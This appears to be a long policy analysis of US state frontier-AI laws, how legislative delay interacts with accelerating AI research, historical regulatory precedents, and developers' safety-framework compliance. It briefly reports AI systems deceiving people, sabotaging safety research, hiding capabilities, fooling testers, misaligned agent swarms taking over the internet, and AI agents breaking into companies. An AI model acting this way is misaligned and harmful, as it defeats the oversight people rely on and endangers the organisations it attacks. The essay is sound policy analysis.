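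A legislature's delay allows more AI progress if the pace keeps accelerating than if it has accelerated only once. If the pace has doubled and stays there, a three-year delay allows as much progress as six years at the old rate. If the pace doubles again in each of the next two years, the same delay allows 2 + 4 + 8, or 14, years' worth. METR measured a single acceleration, which is consistent with either case.

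There are good reasons to be careful even with the single step. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the conclusion. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could show other developers how to go faster.

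Two figures are evidence against a runaway process so far. Employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but the models are improving at only 1.9 times the old pace. If the reports were accurate and progress depended only on people's work, the models should be improving far faster. The employees may overestimate the help, something else, such as the computing power for experiments, may be limiting the research, or the newest gains may not have reached the benchmarks yet. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the coming year, so this evidence is more reassuring about 2026 than about 2027.

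Humans were still in charge of the work. According to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, though the pace could increase further by default. Amodei also thinks models cannot yet build their successors without human help but may be able to soon.

His waiting period is meant for that moment, and it shows how a measure can become ineffective. While the newest model is much better at research than the previous one, keeping it out of the laboratory for 60 days meaningfully slows the company's progress. Once last year's model can run the whole research programme, the company can obey the rule and continue almost as before. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, already thinks the proposal would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line".

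### Eighteen months in Illinois

Even when a law passes quickly, its requirements may start much later. Illinois' audit duty begins about 18 months after Governor Pritzker signed SB 315. The time horizon, which is the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, gives a rough idea of how much AI could advance in that time. METR's measurements going back to 2019 show the horizon doubling about every 7 months, but several estimates published in 2026, including one from the AI Futures Project, put the recent doubling time at 4 months or slightly more.

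Over eighteen months, the length of tasks the best model can complete would double 4.5 times at the faster rate, growing about 23-fold, and about 2.6 times at the slower rate, growing about 6-fold. Suppose that on the day Pritzker signed, the best model could complete tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, and succeed half the time. At the slower rate, that length would reach 59 hours when the audit duty starts, or about a week and a half of work. At the faster rate, it would reach 226 hours, or nearly six weeks.

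These are extrapolations, and METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A factor of 23 also doesn't make an audit 23 times less useful, because an auditor can check compliance for a model of any ability. But a company that wrote its tests for a model with a ten-hour horizon might run all of them on a model that can work alone for weeks, and pass the audit even though no one had examined the new danger. Requiring companies to rewrite their tests whenever capabilities changed would help more than an earlier start date.

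### Dependence and competition

Hospitals, banks and ministries that build their work around AI will resist any order to switch it off. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. With each year of delay, a recall, such as the one the European Commission can order, would anger more people and interrupt more services.

Most of the proposals limit only new models, which weakens this mechanism. People who rely on an existing model would keep it under both the MIRI treaty and Amodei's waiting period. The companies and their shareholders, however, depend on new models. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and later that month adopted a 14-day waiting period, far short of the 60 to 90 days its chief executive was recommending for everyone. The Straits Times linked the gap to the pressure to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors.

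A single company's choice is poor evidence of what a law could achieve, since a law would also restrain its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how each company might prefer that all of them slow down, yet lose by doing so alone. Anthropic did delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks without any law. But with far more money at stake, the industry will have more reason to fight a strict bill in 2029 than it had in 2025, and more resources to do so.

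Rival countries pose a similar problem on a larger scale. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They also think that the longer governments wait, the more likely it is that chips will spread and that the supply chain will no longer be concentrated in a few companies. Either change would make secret projects harder to find.

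In September 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government wanted a slowdown. President Trump rejected the idea, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment so that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. These restrictions may allow more time for domestic rules, but they could also make Chinese officials less willing to admit the foreign inspectors that the MIRI treaty requires.

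However, delay can also help an agreement. In the same month, the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real companies. Governments sometimes become willing to negotiate over a danger once it is no longer hypothetical. Delay makes verification harder but may make the politics easier, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

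### How much time there might be

Forecasters disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive. Amodei thinks one or two more years of scaling are likely to produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033. In July 2026, forecasts on the site Metaculus were August 2028 for a weak form of general AI and October 2032 for a more demanding one. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed that spring, gave a median date of 2050 for general AI, assuming it arrives before 2100.

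Part of the gap comes from different definitions. The institute asked about AI that outperforms a professional in the top 10% of the field in every mainly non-physical occupation, far more than Metaculus requires for its earlier date. The institute has also warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Bengio and colleagues thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically.

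A stronger law in 2030 would be about twenty years early for general AI if the panel is right, but late if Amodei is. The state laws, however, target mass-casualty harm, and a model doesn't need to outperform lawyers and accountants to help someone make a nerve agent. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over much of the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He may well be wrong, and he sells the technology he is describing. Still, someone who accepts the 2050 date can also expect some of the relevant dangers to arrive this decade.

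### Controls that could improve with time

Delay also has benefits for a future regulator. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, and he compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models a "gold mine" by comparison and believes an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk. On this view, a slowdown is more useful in 2026 than it was in 2023, an exception to the rule that earlier is better. That doesn't imply it would be even more useful in 2029, if by then the models have become too capable to study safely.

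Large data centres could also make a computing cap easier to enforce. Companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in them, and a building that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical mainly because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. They would start by giving inspectors physical access to the chips. They hope engineers can later build tamper-resistant monitoring into the hardware, which would allow more freedom with fewer inspections.

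The largest training runs may become easier to police while the computing power needed for any particular capability keeps falling. A government in 2029 could be able to stop companies from building the world's most powerful model but struggle to stop a small group from reproducing the most powerful model of 2026. Someone worried mainly about superintelligence can therefore wait longer for a cap on computing power than someone worried mainly about terrorists.

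### When later is costlier and when it is useless

Delay can make a rule more expensive without making it ineffective, and people who say that delay destroys the chance of control often confuse the two. The difference can change whether it is better to pass a law now or wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stronger law passed today would remove 30% of the risk, and that a better-designed law passed in two years would remove 50% if nothing had changed. If delay weakened the later law so much that it removed less than 30%, it would be better to pass the law today.

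If delay only makes enforcement harder, so that the later law loses a fifth of its effect, that law still removes 40% of the risk, and waiting is better. If the later law has an even chance of being useless, it removes 25% on average, and passing the cruder law today is better. The two options are equally good when the chance of uselessness is 40%. That threshold would be lower if any harm occurred during the two years, or if the cruder law could be passed now and improved later.

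Most of these mechanisms seem to make later restrictions harder rather than impossible. Legislators can lower a threshold, extend a law to internal use, hire more inspectors and bargain with more countries, but each step will be harder in 2029 than today. Once a model's weights are published or stolen, however, control over that model is lost entirely. Automated research could be just as irreversible if it went from manageable to unmanageable within a few months, which METR's evidence neither establishes nor rules out. The case for acting quickly is therefore stronger for rules on weights than for computing caps. Yet none of the three state laws requires a company to secure its weights to any particular standard or stops it from publishing them.

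A legislature could create a stronger power before it is ready to use it. It might authorise an agency to halt a model once independent tests showed that it could, for example, guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The "Pacing the Frontier" signatories asked for something close to this, and Scher and colleagues include a plan that builds up to their treaty in stages. Such a law would avoid burdening harmless models and save months or years of drafting after the first warning. It would need testers whom the model could not fool and a trigger based on what a model can do, since a threshold of 10^26 operations would become less effective every year.

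## What happened after weak first laws in other fields

Congress took three statutes and 56 years to require American companies to prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and the first statute was mostly about labels. Supporters of the first-step position hope that AI law will strengthen in the same way, preferably faster. Governments moved faster on the ozone layer, going from a research agreement to a planned ban on ozone-depleting chemicals in about five years. US laws on toxic chemicals and cigarettes are discouraging cases. Congress left the chemical law unreformed for 25 years after a court struck down most of the rule that was its main test case, and it wrote the first cigarette law partly to prevent stricter rules.

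### Drugs, from labels to approval

Members of Congress introduced nearly 100 food and drug bills between 1879 and 1906, according to *Part I*, an official history by the Food and Drug Administration. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, with its nauseating picture of the meatpacking industry, helped one finally pass, and President Theodore Roosevelt signed it on 30 June 1906. The law let the government seize mislabelled or adulterated products and prosecute the sellers. It also required labels to declare any of eleven dangerous ingredients, including heroin and cocaine, but it didn't require companies to test a drug before selling it.

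In 1911 the Supreme Court weakened the law by ruling that it covered false statements about a drug's identity or ingredients, but not about what the drug could cure. Congress amended the law the next year to cover false claims about cures, but required the government to prove that the seller intended to defraud people. This protected sellers who could plausibly claim to believe in their own medicine, and officials lost several cases over egregious products.

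In the 1930s the FDA put together an exhibit of products that were legal under the 1906 food and drug act. It included a radium tonic that slowly killed the people who drank it and an eyelash dye that had permanently blinded a woman. A reporter called the exhibit the American Chamber of Horrors. The FDA's *Part II* recounts that a bill to replace the act still spent five years in Congress without passing.

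In September 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began shipping Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid version of a drug that doctors had safely prescribed as tablets and powder. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. It killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug*. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the replacement law on 25 June 1938, less than ten months after the first shipments.

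Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, explains how little authority the FDA had during the emergency. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If the company had called the medicine a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to recover it. SB 53 has a similar weakness, because it makes a penalty depend largely on a company's choice of words.

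Still, the 1906 act had given the FDA three decades of practice at inspecting and seizing products by 1937. Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search for the elixir. They checked thousands of order slips, questioned the company's 200 salesmen, and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, was already pressing for a stronger law and used the deaths to argue for it. This supports the claim that a modest law can build an agency that later campaigns for a stronger law and can enforce it, though in this case the stronger law took more than 30 years and a mass poisoning.

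The 1938 act required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, authorised factory inspections and let the agency seek injunctions. But companies did not have to show that the drug worked, and they could start selling it if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

Another bill was pending in Congress when doctors abroad discovered that thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports more than 10,000 cases worldwide. The FDA had not approved the drug, although about 20,000 Americans had taken it in an unregulated trial. Ballentine credits the 1938 act with sparing the United States a disaster on the scale of Germany's. President Kennedy signed the bill on 10 October 1962. It required companies to prove their drugs were effective and to wait for the FDA's approval.

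Thalidomide was a safety failure, but the best-known requirement of the 1962 law is that drugs be effective, which the bill's sponsors had already wanted. In 1938, by contrast, Congress had rewritten the pending bill's drug provisions to address the disaster that had just happened. In both cases, an existing bill gave Congress something to pass while the public was still angry.

### Ozone, from research to a phase-out

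In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed its members to research, monitoring and sharing information but set no limits on any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. It gave industrialised countries until the late 1990s to halve their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to phase out those CFCs by 2000 and to control more chemicals.

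The treaties made this easier in two ways. The Vienna Convention provided for later protocols, so negotiators could add binding limits under it. The Montreal Protocol let its members vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covered, if the countries in favour accounted for at least half of the members' consumption. The new limits bound every member without another round of ratification. Adding a new chemical still required a formal amendment, and governments used both procedures in London.

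Economics also helped. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest producer, DuPont, was developing replacements that it could sell once governments restricted the old products. Countries could also adopt stricter rules at home at any time.

Diplomats agreed to the Montreal limits before scientists had confirmed what was causing the ozone loss over Antarctica, and before anyone could attribute a death to it. Of these cases, ozone therefore best supports the view that a warning can be enough. The speed is less impressive when measured from 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland first warned that CFCs could destroy ozone. Binding international limits took another 13 years.

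### Toxic chemicals and the asbestos ban

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 was a stronger law on paper because it let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ban a chemical. Rothschild (2023), in *Unreasonable Risk*, describes why it achieved so little. Companies had to submit new chemicals for review, but tens of thousands already in use stayed on the market without safety testing. The EPA could restrict an existing chemical only if it presented an "unreasonable risk", a term the statute did not define. New York's original RAISE Act used the same phrase in its release ban.

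The EPA chose asbestos as its test case because the dangers were well known. It announced its plans in 1979 and issued a final rule in July 1989, banning almost all asbestos products in three stages. The timing of the stages depended partly on when manufacturers would have substitutes. The agency estimated that the rule would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on whether it discounted future benefits, and would cost $450 million to $800 million. That is roughly $2 million to $5 million per life.

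The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the EPA's asbestos rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges found that the agency lacked substantial evidence for a ban and had not properly considered less burdensome measures. The agency had also revealed an important method of estimating people's exposure only after the public hearings ended. According to the EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*, the bans that survived covered new uses of asbestos and a few existing products, such as flooring felt.

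The EPA did not try again, and for the next 25 years many officials and campaigners blamed the statute. They thought that if a decade of work couldn't justify a ban on asbestos, no analysis could satisfy the law's requirement to weigh costs against benefits. Rothschild disputes this, using the agency's internal records. She found that the White House budget office caused most of the delay after the asbestos industry lobbied it. The EPA then ignored risks to the general population and assumed that protective equipment would shield workers, so it undercounted the deaths a ban would prevent. It also refused to put a monetary value on the lives it did count. She thinks a fuller analysis would have shown that the ban was worth its cost.

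If she is right, better wording alone would not protect a future release ban for AI models. The agency enforcing it would need to prepare a case that could survive in court, possibly while other parts of its own government were trying to stop it.

Pressure from the states eventually led to reform. By the 2010s they had more than 1,100 laws on chemical harms, and manufacturers often changed their products nationwide to satisfy the strictest state. After Maine banned the chemical BPA from children's products, the toymaker Hasbro removed it from all of its toys. The chemical industry asked Congress for uniform federal rules, and Congress amended the act in 2016.

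The EPA can no longer consider costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. In return, Democrats accepted broader preemption, which bars states from restricting a chemical if the EPA finds that it poses no unreasonable risk. Rothschild thinks Democrats gave up too much to solve the wrong problem. She argues that the first Trump administration then kept its risk assessments narrow to avoid finding that chemicals were dangerous, which could leave neither the federal government nor the states able to control them.

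Rothschild cites an estimate that asbestos kills more than 40,000 people a year in the United States, or about 110 a day, slightly more than the elixir killed in total. But asbestos victims usually fall ill decades after exposure, so Congress never faced a single event that forced it to respond. Lawmakers could just as easily put off responding to AI harm that accumulates across many small incidents.

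### Cigarette labels and the federal ceiling

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer. The Federal Trade Commission responded with a rule that would have required cigarette labels and advertisements to disclose the danger, starting in 1965. Before the rule took effect, Congress passed the *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (1965).

The act required each packet to carry a one-line warning that smoking might be hazardous. It also barred federal agencies and states from requiring any other health statement on packets, or any health statement in advertisements for correctly labelled cigarettes. One of its stated purposes, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act and Preemption Revisited* (2009), was to protect commerce "to the maximum extent" consistent with informing the public. A *New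 York Times* editorial called it "a shocking piece of special-interest legislation", in a passage reproduced by the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy.

*In the Matter of Amendment of Part* (1969), a notice from the FCC, the federal broadcasting regulator, explains that the advertising provisions were due to expire in mid-1969 so that Congress could review them. The FTC proposed warnings in advertisements again that May, and Congress responded by barring such warnings for another two years.

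It also strengthened the warning on packets and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. But the same law, which resulted from a scheduled review, restricted the states further by barring them from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising of properly labelled cigarettes.

In 2001 the Supreme Court relied on that ceiling to strike down a Massachusetts rule against outdoor cigarette advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. States could still regulate sales to minors and smoking in public places, so the ceiling did not stop all progress. Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in 2009, 44 years after the first law. It gave federal regulators the power to require different warnings on packets without asking Congress, as the United States Code's *Preemption* section shows.

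*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses the example of cigarettes to argue for stronger disclosure early on. It notes that the companies pushed for the single-line warning and fought tougher proposals, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on packets. A sceptic could reply that the regulator already had a stronger rule ready, and Congress used the weak law to get rid of it. Supporters of SB 53 need to show that it didn't get rid of New York's release ban in the same way.

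### What the faster cases had in common

The table compares the cases on four features that might explain why some laws became stronger sooner than others.

| First law | Visible disaster | Power to tighten rules without a new statute | Preemption | Substitutes | Time to a stronger law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, 1906 | Elixir deaths | Very little | No general ceiling | Tablets and powder | 32 years |
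| Drugs, 1938 | Thalidomide, mostly abroad | Some | No general ceiling | Other sedatives | 24 years |
| Ozone, 1985 | Antarctic ozone loss, without identifiable deaths | None at first; a two-thirds vote from the Montreal Protocol on | Floor | In development | 2.5 years to limits; 5 to a planned phase-out |
| Chemicals, 1976 | None; deaths spread over decades | Yes, but the main attempt failed in court | Limited until 2016 | Varied by product | 40 years |
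| Cigarettes, 1965 | None; deaths spread over decades | Congress blocked the FTC | Ceiling | Few that smokers wanted | 4 years to a stronger label; 44 to power over warnings |
| State AI laws, 2025–26 | No mass deaths | New York can add reporting rules | No general federal ceiling so far | Depends on the danger | Unknown |

A sudden disaster seems to help a great deal, since drug law advanced after two of them, while asbestos and cigarettes killed far more people with less effect on the law. An alarming enough measurement can sometimes have the same effect, as it did with ozone. The state AI laws might produce such a measurement through their risk assessments and incident reports. But people could see the ozone loss on a graph, and scientists in many countries could check it, while much of the evidence about AI models comes from the companies that sell them.

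The power to tighten rules without a new statute probably matters even more for a technology that changes quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the examples of regulators reevaluating pesticides as the science develops and officials revising building codes as engineering and fire safety advance. Of the early AI laws, the EU's comes closest to these examples and to the ozone arrangement, while California's leaves any change in its definitions to the legislature.

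Courts can still block a regulator that has the power to act without new legislation. The EPA could ban a chemical without going back to Congress, but it had to prove to a judge that no gentler measure would work, and it lost its most important case. Votes under the Montreal Protocol required no such proof in an American court. People drafting a stronger AI law should probably spend as much time on the standard of proof as on the regulator's powers.

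The AI laws have so far avoided the worst feature of the cigarette act, which was its preemption of state laws. That could change if Congress passed a national standard, and the chemical law shows why companies might support one. The chemical industry had a reason to want federal reform because state laws were multiplying, but it also wanted those laws restrained.

Substitutes are harder to judge. A company could train a model on data that excludes dangerous pathogen research, and most customers would never notice. A ban on models that help people make biological weapons might therefore cost little, as banning one toxic solvent did. Substitutes are harder to find for models that can carry out cyberattacks, because the same skill is used to find weaknesses whether the goal is to attack a system or repair it. Companies that want AI to do AI research have even less use for a model that can't.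 The industry would probably fight rules against that capability much harder than rules against help with nerve agents.

SB 53 became law in September 2025. If AI law then developed at the pace of the ozone treaties, binding limits would arrive around March 2028 and something like a phase-out of the most dangerous models at the end of 2030. At the pace of the drug laws, Congress would require proof of safety in 2057 and proof of effectiveness in 2081. Anyone who expects dangerous capabilities within a few years and sees early laws as a useful first step is counting on AI law to develop at least as quickly as in the fastest of these cases.

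### Why these cases prove less than they seem to

Five first laws are too few to separate the effects of four features. The ozone case combined an alarming discovery, a flexible treaty and profitable substitutes, so any of them could explain the success. The cases were also chosen after their outcomes were known. People remember the 1906 drug act because it led to the modern FDA, and the asbestos ruling because it was a spectacular failure. Historians rarely write about a disclosure law that stayed in force for 50 years and changed nothing, so these cases probably make first laws look more productive than they are.

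It could also hide some successes, because a modest law that solved its problem would never have needed a stronger one. A fairer test would track every federal safety statute passed from, say, 1950 to 1980 for the 20 years after it passed.

Even in the successful cases, the stronger law might have come sooner if the weak one had never passed. This is easier to judge by looking at what else was likely at the time. Before 1906, Congress had rejected or ignored food and drug bills for 27 years and showed little sign of being about to require proof of safety, so the labelling law probably did little to delay a stronger one. In 1965, by contrast, the FTC had a stronger cigarette rule ready when Congress passed its weaker law. California's SB 53 looks more like the 1906 act, because the governor had already vetoed a stronger bill. New York's law is closer to the cigarette case, though a threatened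 veto may mean that the stronger version never had a real chance of becoming law.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cautions that pesticides, buildings and cars stay within a territory that one government can regulate, while computing technologies cross borders. Drivers can also make themselves safer immediately by fastening a seat belt, but nobody can opt out of the effects of AI on society. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, the US government required belts in new cars in 1968, and in a 1984 poll 65% of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them. The report concludes that AI policy has only a fraction of the time that seat belts had.

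### Disasters that a society can survive

The drug laws advanced because people died, which is a serious objection to using them as a model. The elixir killed about a hundred people, but Congress could still hold hearings, and inspectors recovered almost 98% of the supply. A first disaster with an AI model could be far larger, especially if it involved an engineered virus or a system that its developer could no longer control. If the model were open-weight, inspectors could recover none of the copies. Waiting for a catastrophe to prompt better AI laws is therefore a poor defence, because it might then be too late to improve them.

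Supporters of the first-step position can reply that smaller incidents may be enough. American legislators acted on thalidomide although most of the victims were in other countries, and governments acted on ozone before they could count any victims. The AI break-ins of 2026 could have a similar effect.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes a case that should make people cautious about this reply. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that was supposed to count the machines connected to the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day, and he couldn't stop it. This was almost an ideal small disaster, because newspapers covered it, nobody died, and researchers had been warning about the underlying weaknesses for years. Morris was convicted under a 1986 computer crime law and received probation,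 a fine and community service. But the weaknesses remained, and they became much harder to fix once businesses had built on top of them.

One possible reason is that the worm had an obvious culprit, so the existing law seemed to have dealt with it. Another is that Congress had no security bill close to passing, whereas it had drug bills close to passing in 1937 and 1962. If the second explanation is right, it is a reason to draft a release ban and argue over its details now, even if it has no chance of passing this year. People who support modest laws and people who despise them could work on that together.

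A bill that is ready still takes time to pass. Congress had already spent five years on the text when the elixir deaths became public, and it needed about eight more months to pass the law. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones in half that time.

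## How companies and regulators have acted under the laws

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 is in force, so the American record covers one state and less than a year. In that time most of the large developers have published new or revised safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate document to satisfy the law, so the law may not cover some of their more specific promises.

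### What the companies published, and what they had published already

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of the safety frameworks of twelve developers. All twelve had published one by February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. These are eight of them, with what they published between December 2025 and September 2026:

| Developer | First framework | New documents around and after the law's start |
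|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Compliance framework in December 2025, revised three times; voluntary policy rewritten in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Compliance framework in May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Revised framework in April 2026 |
| Meta | February 2025 | Revised framework in April 2026 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Revised framework in February 2026 |
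| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Revised frameworks in December 2025 and June 2026 |
| Amazon | February 2025 | None |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | None |

Some companies were also already publishing reports like those SB 53 requires with each new model. Anthropic pointed out in December 2025 that it already released system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and safety tests, and that other companies had adopted similar approaches. It described the law as formalising "achievable transparency practices that responsible labs already voluntarily follow". In its view, the law's benefit was that companies could no longer quietly abandon these practices when competition intensified.

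That benefit could be real even if the documents look the same as before. Zhu cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard, which found that developers became less transparent after initially improving. If voluntary disclosure was already declining, a law that only kept it steady would still have helped. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the state's page for companies filing under SB 53, says that some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent and insufficient.

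The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February, a month after SB 53 took effect, which was too early to judge what the law had changed. Zhu's September study looks only at whether companies are open about changing their promises. Zhu traced each commitment from one version of a framework to the next, noted whether it had become stronger or weaker, and checked whether the company's account of the revision disclosed the change.

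Microsoft, for example, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but its February 2026 version requires this only every twelve. The company's list of changes mentions "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Zhu counts this change as partly announced because a reader learns that the schedule changed, but not that the discussions could become half as frequent.

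Eight of the twelve revisions that Zhu traced came with some account of what had changed. For those eight, companies clearly announced 36% of the 392 material changes, partly announced 34% and left out 30%. They clearly announced 48% of the changes that strengthened a commitment, but only 30% of those that weakened, removed or relocated one. Across all twelve revisions, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them.

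The companies also added 173 new commitments, which Zhu counted separately, and some of the old ones may have been useless, so the frameworks did not necessarily become three quarters weaker. The coding also has weaknesses, since Claude models, which Anthropic makes, did much of it and no human apart from Zhu checked it independently. The models mostly agreed about whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker, but often disagreed about whether a company had announced the change fully or only in part.

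Zhu found no improvement after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Companies failed to clearly announce 60% of changes in the three revisions before then and 67% in the five after. Zhu rightly draws no causal conclusion from so few revisions. The comparison is also flawed because over a third of the later changes come from a policy that Anthropic regards as voluntary and separate from its SB 53 framework. A fairer test would use only the documents that companies publish to comply with the law.

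The Microsoft change is small, but it suggests that a legal minimum, while preventing careless companies from doing less, may also give careful ones a reason to do only what it requires. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires them to reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months. Microsoft had been reassessing its framework more often than that, and cited its regulatory obligations when it moved to the legal minimum.

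xAI's record raises a more direct question about compliance. In its December 2025 framework, the company would deploy a system only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. This was a forgiving standard, but outsiders could check it. In June 2026 xAI replaced it with a general promise to apply acceptance criteria to each risk it identified, including a margin of safety.

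Zhu counted 44 material changes in that revision, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and found no published account of any of them. SB 53 requires a published justification for any "material modification" but doesn't define the term. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law and may have missed a published justification. But if xAI is covered and published none, this looks like a simpler case for a prosecutor than the one that drew public attention.

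These documents show compliance on paper, but not whether any company tested a model for longer, or held one back, because of SB 53. Evidence of lower risk would be something like a release that a company delayed to keep a promise in its framework, or a difference in safeguards between developers the law covers and similar ones it doesn't.

### The accusation against OpenAI

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the company's first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it has used since 2023 to classify dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

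The framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. The Midas Project said OpenAI had apparently released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had given this reading in the safety report it published with the model. It also said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

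OpenAI complied with its framework only if high cyber risk wasn't enough by itself to trigger the framework's requirements and the model lacked long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the documents were unambiguous. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

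However, the attorney general would have to prove a violation, so uncertainty on either point helps the company. SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they also tend to read penalties narrowly, which would help it. Neither approach clearly applies to a framework that a company writes and a state enforces.

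Both groups of critics were already in dispute with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode, and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said his group had received a nearly identical subpoena. OpenAI linked the Encode subpoena to its litigation with Elon Musk. These disputes are a reason to check the critics' accusation carefully, but they based it on public documents.

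The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Mission Local reported that the office has since announced an investigation into a different matter, the Hugging Face break-in. Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted that enforcement would begin with outsiders reading a company's documents and talking to the press, and the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex began in much the same way.

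If OpenAI had noticed the problem a month earlier, it could have rewritten the disputed sentence, published the new version with a justification, and released the same model with the same safeguards. Johnston called the apparent violation embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". A company can break this rule by being careless or dishonest about its plan, but a careful company with a bad plan is unlikely to.

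### OpenAI's second framework

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the laws in California and the EU. This is now the company's official framework under SB 53. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework as its own approach to severe risks, including where its practices go beyond what the law requires.

In the new document, OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. A model reaches the second tier for weapons, for example, if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats. The tiers for loss of control are mostly "exploratory", and the company has not yet set tiers for harmful manipulation.

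OpenAI describes the capabilities in some detail but is much less specific about what it will do when a model has them. It promises "appropriate safety mitigations" tailored to the model, but the section on mitigations doesn't require a particular safeguard at any level of risk. Someone would need such a requirement to repeat the Midas Project's complaint.

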